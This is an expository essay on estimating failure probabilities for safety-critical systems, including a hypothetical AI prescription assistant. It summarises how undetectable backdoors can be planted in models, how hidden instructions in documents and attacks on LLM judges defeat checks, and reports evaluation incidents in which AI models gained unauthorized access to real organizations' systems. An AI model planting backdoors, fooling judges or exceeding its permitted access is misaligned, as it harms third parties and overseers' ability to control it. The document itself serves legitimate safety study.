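Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. If management had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million.

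A leak in a solid rocket booster destroyed Challenger, and booster failure had been on NASA's lists for years. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study found a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. An internal analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center used 1 in 100,000. Feynman, working from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, thought that a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible with great care. He then applied the union bound by doubling this rate, because each shuttle had two boosters.

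*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a later NASA study, used a detailed risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at milestones from the first flight onwards. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights because engineers had not recognized its main sources. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and by the end of the program it was lower by almost a factor of ten. At one point, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

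In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) used these results to estimate how much risk a careful analyst would have missed at the time. Hamlin's reconstruction gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what engineers had learned from the two accidents and recalculated. The risk was about 5 times what a detailed analysis would have shown just before Challenger's last flight, and about 3 times what one would have shown before the 87th flight.

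In these ratios, Benjamin and colleagues count both risks that nobody knew about and risks that people knew about but underestimated. The booster leak was an underestimated risk. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the booster seals on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The distinction makes little difference to the total in a safety case, since harm from an underestimated event exceeds the budget just as harm from an unlisted one does. It does affect the remedy, because a longer list would not have corrected the estimate of the booster's failure rate.

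### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, one of the two investigators of the Therac-25, has the more basic objection that fault trees encourage engineers to look for parts that fail, while accidents can happen when every part does what its designers intended. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because, as Benjamin and colleagues recount, two organizations used different units for the same thruster data, though each organization's work made sense in its own units. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents have come from flaws in the requirements, such as omissions and situations the designers had not considered, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all.

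Something similar could happen in the clinics. The makers of the checking program might raise its threshold for warnings because they know a doctor reviews every order. The doctors might review orders faster because the program rarely warns them. More dangerous interactions would then get through, even though both decisions are reasonable and nothing malfunctions.

Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organizations. For each control action, the analyst uses four standard prompts to identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe, then looks for ways those circumstances could arise. Here are the four prompts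 for one of the assistant's actions, issuing a renewal.

| Prompt | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The assistant issues no renewal, and a patient with epilepsy runs out of medication |
| The action happens | The assistant renews a drug that a specialist has told the patient to stop |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The assistant renews a blood thinner before the latest blood test arrives |
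| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant renews for twelve months when the patient needs a review after three |

The first row shows a gap in the fault tree. The top event was "harmful order", which leaves out harm to a patient who gets no order at all. A probability per order can't capture this harm either, so the team would have to use probabilities per renewal request and recalculate every bound.

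*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. The sketch is about AI control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if the model is trying to get around them. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions from the sketch's scenario and found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Mylius also notes that none of the leading AI companies describes in detail a structured method for finding hazards, and recommends using STPA alongside existing methods or as a check on their coverage.

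STPA doesn't supply probabilities, so it can't replace the sum. Its prompts make the search for failures systematic, but only within the diagram. An analyst who leaves a controller or a connection out of the diagram will miss any failures that depend on it.

Defenders of fault trees can answer that the method isn't limited to broken parts. "The two teams use different units" can also be a basic event, once somebody has thought of it. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* concedes that fault trees give useful information about which failures or combinations of failures lead to harm, even when the numbers for software are doubtful. Jones blames the Shuttle disasters on the absence of quantified risk analysis. During the Apollo program, NASA's analysts calculated a chance of success below 5%, and the administrator stopped the work because he feared such numbers would harm the agency. The Shuttle's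 designers then accepted dangers, such as the lack of a crew escape system, that an honest calculation might have ruled out. When NASA took up the method again after Challenger, it estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100, close to the Shuttle's eventual failure rate.

Apollo lost no crew in space, so the discouraging calculation was either much too pessimistic or, as Jones believes, prompted extraordinary effort. The Shuttle evidence is better, but the later analysts had a catastrophe and two dozen successful flights to learn from. Their success shows that experience can correct a list until it is good enough. A developer who needs the number before the first accident lacks that experience, as NASA did in 1981.

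### What learned systems add to the problem

A chatbot accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of a thousand fragments each. The real obstacle is that nobody has a rule that sorts these inputs into a manageable number of classes and guarantees that a trained network behaves similarly within each. The Miller–Rabin test also has unlimited possible inputs, but its proof works because one mathematical rule covers all composite numbers. The chatbot's outputs are equally open-ended, so restricting them, as the five-field form does, is one of the few ways to get a complete list.

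To build a fault tree, engineers also have to divide the system into parts with known functions. They can divide the clinics' whole system into the assistant, the checking program and the doctor, but the assistant itself may not have a separate component for reading doses that could fail while its other components work.

Harm can also occur without any technical failure. *R-BED* treats harm from behaviour that meets every requirement and harm from misuse separately from harm that follows a failure. Suppose the assistant keeps renewing a sedative for an elderly patient at the dose in the record, exactly as the clinics specified. A panel of pharmacists may judge the order likely to cause a fall, but tests that compare orders with the specification would still count it as correct. For misuse, *R-BED* multiplies the probability that someone attempts it by the probability that the attempt succeeds.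 The probability of an attempt depends on what the system can do and how well it is protected, so an estimate made before release may not hold afterwards.

Someone could also plant a failure deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor, a secret way of changing a model's output, so that no efficient test will find it. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a check to the model that looks for a signed message in unimportant details of the input, such as tiny variations in the colours of an image. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs would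 have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

A tester who can read the model's internals might notice this check. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete network and its training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and detecting this would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces backdoors, and this stronger version does not cover today's large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, for instance by adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the results.

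The theorem limits what testing can prove in a safety case. The team can still list "somebody has planted a backdoor" as a failure event, but the bound on its probability has to come from something other than testing, such as strict control over who trains the model and on what machines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that AI safety cases largely lack this kind of evidence about the development process.

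Tests of AI models produced unlisted failure events in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration allowed it, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests knew. Some models found real systems, mistook them for part of the exercise, and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found these cases in six of them.

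OpenAI (2026) then reported that its models had also reached the internet in tests by the same partner, and had gone beyond the permitted boundaries in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Because internet access was deliberate in the institute's test, a team that had learned from the misconfiguration and added "the test machine is online by accident" to its list would still have missed this event.

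Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The harm came from a combination of an open connection, a false statement in the instructions and a task that rewarded persistence, much as one would expect from Leveson's argument. The sum needed a separate term for the probability that the assumption "the tests are isolated from the internet" was false. Anthropic says it could have found the problem earlier by checking every connection beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran.

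Listed failures have also had more attention than unlisted ones. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), where he disputes Anthropic's claim that its list of eight threat pathways is sufficient. Developers have prepared for the dangers on their list, so success against those is little evidence of how they would cope with one they had not foreseen.

### Estimating the part that nobody has listed

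Even so, the residual event doesn't have to be a pure guess. The crudest approach borrows a ratio from other industries. Benjamin and colleagues compare the risk from unknown and underappreciated sources with the risk from known sources, and recommend a margin for new systems:

| Kind of system | Extra risk as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 actual uses, and the risk has levelled off | 0 |
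| New, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | about 1 |
| New, with either unfamiliar technology or pressure on cost and schedule, but not the worst of both | about 2 |
| New, unfamiliar technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 |
| As above, with extreme time pressure and a rigid hierarchy | up to 9 |

Nuclear power also provides some evidence that a list of failure events can be incomplete. A 1975 American study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Worldwide, three cores melted in about 15,000 years of operation, roughly four times the predicted rate. Only one of these accidents, at Fukushima, came from a risk the analysts had considered.

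The clinics' budget looks optimistic by this standard. It allots 4 in 100,000 to the residual event and 6 to the three listed events combined, a ratio of about 0.7. With a ratio of 4, the residual event would be 24 in 100,000, and the total of 30 would be three times the target. To meet the target of 10, the team would have to bring the listed events down to 2 and leave 8 for everything else. However, the ratios come mostly from rockets, and the clinics' actual ratio could be higher than a typical one.

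A system's own history is a better guide. Feynman used it for the Shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of these failures occurred in the first half of that time and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission uses each engine for 500 seconds, this gave a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He then added the risk from known but unsolved problems. His sum therefore included a residual term based on how often the engines had failed unexpectedly before.

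The Good–Turing estimator approximates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared in a sample. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose pharmacists examine 10,000 orders drawn at random from the assistant's actual work and find 20 harmful ones. Nine have an outdated dose, six have a missed interaction, and five are each unlike anything else in the sample. All the harmless orders count as one type. Five types have appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next order shows a new type of failure is 5 in 10,000. That is 50 in 100,000, more than twelve times the share the clinics gave the residual event.

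To see why this works, suppose we take one order out of the sample and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It doesn't exactly when the type occurs once in the whole sample. If we did this for each order in turn, five of the 10,000 would be new, so we can expect about the same rate for the next order. If type i has probability p_i, the expected missing mass after n trials is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all types. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is higher by less than 1/n, so on average the estimate is very slightly too high, which is the cautious direction.

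A safety case needs an upper limit and not just an estimate that is right on average. McAllester and Schapire gave one in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000). With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the sample,

missing mass ≤ (types seen once)/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

The confidence level is 1 − δ. For the clinics, with n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the estimate is 0.0005 and the added margin is 0.092, so the limit is about 9%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so to reduce it to 4 in 100,000, the pharmacists would have to examine about 53 billion orders. At 2,000 a day, that would take over 70,000 years.

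The margin is so wide partly because the theorem has to hold for any number of types with any probabilities. The clinics can get a tighter limit with a simpler method. Every order in the residual event is harmful, so any upper limit on the overall rate of harmful orders is also an upper limit on R. With 20 harmful orders in 10,000, the standard 95% upper limit on the overall rate is about 29 in 10,000, roughly one-thirtieth of McAllester and Schapire's limit.

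Software engineers have found a more promising use for the estimator. Marcel Böhme, in *STADS* (2018), applies it to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for errors. He treats the paths that inputs take through the program's code as species and counts the paths seen only once. If no input has caused an error, and an error would show up as a new path, the probability of finding a new path is an upper limit on the probability of finding an error. New paths are common and a computer can recognize them, so the count is informative long before the first error appears. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic for every input, so a developer applying this method to one would need a different definition of a species.

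### Conditions for a trustworthy estimate

The estimator assumes random and independent draws from the process it describes. Many modern fuzzers violate this assumption because they generate more inputs like those that led to something new, so the chance of finding a given error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that estimators that ignore this greatly underestimate the remaining risk, and an engineer who relied on them might stop a test that should run orders of magnitude longer. Tests by people who try to break an AI model are not random draws either. For the clinics, a sample from last year's orders cannot be used to estimate the risk from an attacker who has just learned how to hide instructions in a letter. The missing mass also excludes any backdoor that no random order would ever trigger, even though its owner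 can use it at will.

Somebody also has to recognize the failures. If the pharmacists overlook a harmful order, they count it as harmless, and a type of failure that they always overlook will never appear as a singleton. Anthropic's review of its test runs relied on an automated search, and Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

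The estimate depends on how finely the pharmacists sort the harmful orders. If they put all 20 in one category, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. If they put each order in its own category, there are 20 singletons and the estimate equals the overall failure rate. The team should therefore fix the categories before looking at the results, and each category should match an event that the team has bounded, or could bound, separately.

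The missing mass does not account for severity. A type of failure that occurs once in ten million orders adds almost nothing to it, even if that failure would send a fatal dose to every patient at once. The clinics' budget treats all harmful orders alike, so the clinics may be able to accept this omission. A developer worried about catastrophe can't rely on a small missing mass, because the most severe failure may be among the rarest.

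If the conditions hold, the team can avoid the wide margin by finalizing its list before drawing a fresh sample of orders. Each new order either shows unlisted harm or doesn't, so the usual confidence limits for a single failure rate apply. Five cases of unlisted harm in 10,000 new orders would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 11 in 10,000.

If the fresh sample contains no harm of any kind, it gives the same limit for the residual event as for all harm together. The team could then use that limit for the total directly, and adding bounds for the listed events would only raise it. The list helps when the team has stronger evidence about the listed failures than the sample provides, for example because an independent barrier catches them. It also helps when listed failures cause most of the harm in the sample and the team can then prevent them without creating new failures.

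## How small a failure probability can testing establish?

Suppose the pharmacists check n orders, picked at random from the assistant's actual work, and find nothing harmful. The observed failure rate is zero, but an assistant that fails once in a million orders would usually pass the same check. The team therefore can't enter zero in the safety case and needs an upper limit on the failure rate instead.

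If each order is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n harmless orders in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below α whenever p exceeds ln(1/α)/n. The team can therefore claim

p ≤ ln(1/α)/n

at confidence level 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the limit is 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that haven't appeared in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) points to the same problem in safety certification, where engineers monitor many failure modes and often observe no failures.

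| Claimed limit | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 154,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

A 95% confidence level means that a team that always follows this rule will claim too low a limit at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular assistant meets its limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

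The clinics' budget allows 3 misread records in 100,000 orders, so the team needs about 100,000 orders with no misread records, or fifty days of the assistant's work. If a pharmacist spends three minutes checking each order, the whole check takes 5,000 hours.

The team also has to fix the sample size before it starts. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method gives exact limits for any number of failures. For one failure the 95% limit is about 4.7/n, so 158,000 orders with one failure give the same limit as 100,000 with none. But a team that plans for 100,000 orders, and continues to 158,000 only if it finds one failure, has two chances to pass. An assistant just over the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team limits the probability of wrongly passing the assistant to 2.5% at each stage, the union bound keeps the total within 5%.

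*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies Clopper and Pearson's method to learned controllers, states that the outcomes must be independent and come from the same distribution. Suppose the 100,000 orders are twenty renewals for each of 5,000 patients, and the assistant treats all of a patient's renewals alike. The sample then counts as only 5,000 independent trials, and the limit rises to 6 in 10,000.

### What the calculation means for language models

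Researchers have recently used the same statistics to certify language models, though for different random processes. *Lumos* (2025) draws prompts independently from a specified distribution and counts the acceptable responses. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, keep one prompt fixed and sample the model's answer many times. Their trials are independent for the same reason as in the server proof, since all the randomness comes from the system's own choices, but the limit covers only that prompt. It also covers only one setting of the model. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. (The temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

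Most safety benchmarks are small compared with the test sizes in the table. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a score should change the odds between two possible harm rates. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it reduces the odds on the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it reduces those odds by a factor of only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. After auditing eight sets of safety tests, Kaur concludes that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

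A poorly chosen statistical formula can greatly overstate the number of tests needed. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples would certify a failure probability of 10^-9 at 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. Under this inequality, the probability that the true mean of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 exceeds their observed average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With t = 10^-9, this bound falls to 1% only when n reaches ln(100)/(2 × 10^-18), or about 2.3 × 10^18. The zero-failure bound needs about 4.6 billion trials, 500 million times fewer.

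Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it must also hold for cases like a fair coin, where random variation is greatest. The share of heads in n tosses typically differs from one half by about 0.5/√n, so estimating it ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many tosses. The number of very rare failures varies much less, since almost every set of a thousand tests contains none. A sharper form of the inequality accounts for this, and when no failures are observed it gives the same 4.6 billion.

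The emergency brake's budget is 10^-9 per hour. If each trial is an hour of driving, even the smaller number would require a fleet of 100,000 cars to drive day and night for more than five years without a failure.

### Testing the whole system or each failure event

A team that has listed m failure events might try to bound each of them from the same n clean trials. At 95% confidence each limit is 3/n, but each also has a 5% chance of being wrong. With ten events, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all ten limits are right. To keep the overall error within α, the team gives each event an error of α/m, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. Each limit becomes ln(m/α)/n, and the sum is

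m × ln(m/α)/n.

For ten events and 95% confidence, the summed bound is 53/n. But the same trials contained no failure of any kind, so the zero-failure bound for "any listed failure" is 3/n. By bounding each event separately and adding the bounds, the team gets a bound almost eighteen times as large.

The loss comes from treating each event as if it could be at its limit regardless of the others. An event with a probability of 5.3/n has a 1 in 200 chance of never occurring in n trials. If ten events that never coincide all had this probability, the chance of seeing none of them would be about 1 in 10^23. Adding the ten limits allows for this case, but a direct count of failures rules it out.

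The team needs 30,000 clean orders to establish the clinics' total target of 1 harmful order in 10,000. If it instead bounds all four rows of the budget from one random sample, the smallest share, 1 in 100,000 for hidden instructions, determines the sample size. With the error split equally among the rows, the team then needs ln(80)/0.00001, or 438,000, clean orders.

Splitting the confidence level raises the final bound much less when the limits don't have to be added together. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) considers how to choose among N candidate prompts for a model that screens out malicious inputs. It computes a Clopper–Pearson limit on the rate of missed attacks for each prompt, with the error probability split across all N, so the developer can pick a prompt after seeing the results and still rely on its limit. Only the chosen prompt's limit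 counts, because the developer uses only that prompt. With a hundred candidates and no missed attacks, that limit rises from 3/n to 7.6/n.

This correction can still decide whether a system is certified. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests rules under which a model answers alone when it reports enough confidence and otherwise passes the question on. With Clopper–Pearson limits corrected in this way, three combinations of model and test were certified as having an error rate below 20%. None was certified as below 10%, although one model's measured error rate was 8.1% when it answered nearly every question.

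### Evidence that makes a list worthwhile

A list still helps when the team has evidence that the random sample doesn't contain, such as a targeted test of a rare condition. The assistant can obey hidden instructions only if a document contains some, so

P(assistant obeys hidden instructions) = P(document contains them) × P(assistant obeys | document contains them).

Suppose at most 1 order in 1,000 comes with a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant can then obey those instructions in up to 1 of every 100 such cases and stay within the budget of 1 in 100,000. A 95% confidence claim allows a 5% chance of error, which the team can split evenly between the limit on how often these documents arrive and the limit on how often the assistant obeys them. Showing the second limit at 97.5% confidence takes 368 tests with such documents, with the assistant obeying in none of them. A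 random sample would need about 300,000 orders to support the same 95% claim, because nearly all of them would have no hidden instructions. The smaller number is enough only if the test documents are like the ones the clinics will receive, which is hard to ensure when attackers write them.

Skilled attacks can also yield more evidence per attempt than ordinary prompts. In an invented example, Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean answers are that its harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Such a campaign helps to decide whether a model is unsafe, but to get an event bound from it, the team would still need to know how often people will attack.

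Physical limits and proofs can bound an event's probability without any trials of the learned system. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that a short conventional program rejects every dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the assistant writes. The remaining doubts are whether the maximum is right and whether the installed program matches the proof.

An independent barrier does not always reduce the amount of testing needed. The clinics allow dangerous drug interactions in 2 orders per 100,000, on the grounds that the assistant overlooks at most 1 per 1,000 orders and the checking program misses at most 1 in 50 of those. If we ignore the split in confidence, the first claim requires 3,000 clean orders and the second requires 150 cases in which the program catches the assistant's oversight. If the assistant overlooks an interaction once in 1,000 orders, collecting 150 genuine cases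 takes about 150,000 orders, the same number the team would need to test the assistant and the program together. The barrier saves testing only if the team can construct realistic oversights, or can show by some other argument that the program's misses are unrelated to the assistant's.

### One failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this obstacle in aviation. Its example is software that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight. At that limit, failures are about 10^10 hours apart on average. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

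They then examine two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first and sixth corrections. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs cause failures less often, so they are harder to find and removing them helps less.

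The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in 10^12. If the team can't assume independence, it has to measure how often versions fail together, and these joint failures must be as rare as the system failures it wants to rule out. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of around 10^-10 per hour. If the real rate were 10^-7, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure at all, and the engineers might take this as confirmation that the versions fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect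 from independent versions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method, Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution and updates it as evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no opinion about the rate and then sees t0 hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving 1,000 more is 50%. To have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more hours, the system must first run for a billion hours without a failure.

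Other evidence gives only limited confidence. If a company's last ten projects all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, a standard formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never let engineers assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Engineers therefore had to provide separate protection.

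Many later writers took 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 as a general limit on how low a failure probability anyone can show for software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

The distinction matters for learned systems because some are much easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day in use, but testers can run it ten times a second, they could establish a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten hours in a little over a year. The prescription assistant also handles separate requests, and a developer can run many copies at once. But Butler and Finelli note that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. According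 to the 2011 review, faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the method of recognizing failures can be trusted.

### Starting from what the developers already know

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge, but it usually requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and nobody can justify one in detail. When there are few or no failures, the result may depend mostly on the unjustified details.

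Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. It builds on work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from an expert's claim about reliability and the expert's confidence in it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Of the many prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim, so that unjustified detail in the prior can't make the result too optimistic.

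Suppose the final claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and n trials have produced no failure. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p with probability 1 − θ. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and the engineering goal is a rate a hundred times lower. Under the zero-failure bound, showing at 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. With the same 90% confidence that the rate of misread records is a hundred times lower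 than claimed, the clinics would need about 25,000 orders without a misread record instead of 100,000.

The method therefore makes the dispute with Littlewood and Strigini more precise but doesn't settle it, because the answer still depends on where the assessor's prior confidence comes from. Strong prior confidence cuts the testing by a factor of four here, and an assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no testing to claim 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting that confidence from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The learned part alone gives much less basis for confidence. No amount of testing can support a limit below the engineering goal ε, since the assessor has given no reason to think the failure rate is lower than that.

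Later work has brought the method closer to practice. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to vehicles whose failure rate changes with a new version or a new environment, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes it among the arguments a safety case could use. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply it to a classifier that decides whether to overrule a car's planned movement, and which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They show that if operational records list failures without their type, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

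Estimating a failure probability from tests requires the assessor to tell which decisions were failures. This is hard when the classifier intervenes, because a safe stop doesn't show whether the stop was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened without it.

### When the grader misses failures

If the pharmacists notice only a share s of harmful orders, the probability that an order is harmful and they notice it is sp. A clean sample bounds this product, so the limit on the failure rate itself becomes

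p ≤ ln(1/α)/(sn).

If they miss half of all harmful orders, 100,000 apparently clean orders support a limit of 6 in 100,000 instead of 3.

The team can also test the graders. If the graders catch all 36 orders in a set known to be harmful, the team can claim with 97.5% confidence that they catch at least 90% of harmful orders. That leaves 2.5% of a 5% total chance of error for the main sample, which then needs about 137,000 clean orders to support the limit of 3 in 100,000. But the 36 orders must be typical of the harmful orders the assistant actually writes, and if those are very rare, the team may have to invent most of the 36.

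Developers often replace human graders with a second language model, called a judge, which makes large samples affordable. A judge also raises false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rate at which a judge reports failures to the true failure rate:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. Feng and colleagues estimate both from a small set of human-graded answers, then allow for the uncertainty of these estimates when they test whether the failure rate is below a threshold. In one comparison with 100 human grades, 10,000 judge grades and a threshold of 25%, every practical method did noticeably worse than a method given the judge's exact error rates.

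When failures are rare, most of the orders a judge flags are false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful orders and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 orders it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, give or take about 30, while a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would add fewer than three alarms. The reported rate therefore can't show whether the system meets the clinics' limit. The pharmacists can remove the false alarms by rechecking the 1,000 flagged orders, which takes 50 hours instead of the 5,000 needed to check every order, but they would still not find the harmful orders the judge missed.

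*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes better use of a few human grades by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges, which introduces a small bias. That tradeoff is reasonable for an estimate, but a safety case would also have to show that the bias doesn't make failures look rarer than they are.

A judge's miss rate can also change from one test to the next. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of a model's answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges perform close to random guessing on answers produced under attack. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognizing explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields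 such as finance. Unsafe advice of this kind is closer to the clinics' problem.

The team can make up for a moderate miss rate with a larger sample, since a rise from 10% to 34% only increases the limit from 3.3/n to 4.5/n. The greater danger is a kind of failure that the judge never detects. Eiras and colleagues also found attacks that made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe. If the clinics' judge can't detect that a certain drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease, s is zero for those orders, and no number of clean results can establish a limit on how often the assistant prescribes it to them.

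## Can a model's rare failures be estimated before they are seen?

The zero-failure bound is never much lower than 3/n for n tests, but a model in use answers far more requests than anyone can test beforehand. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If a model receives a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully, it gives one harmful answer a day on average.

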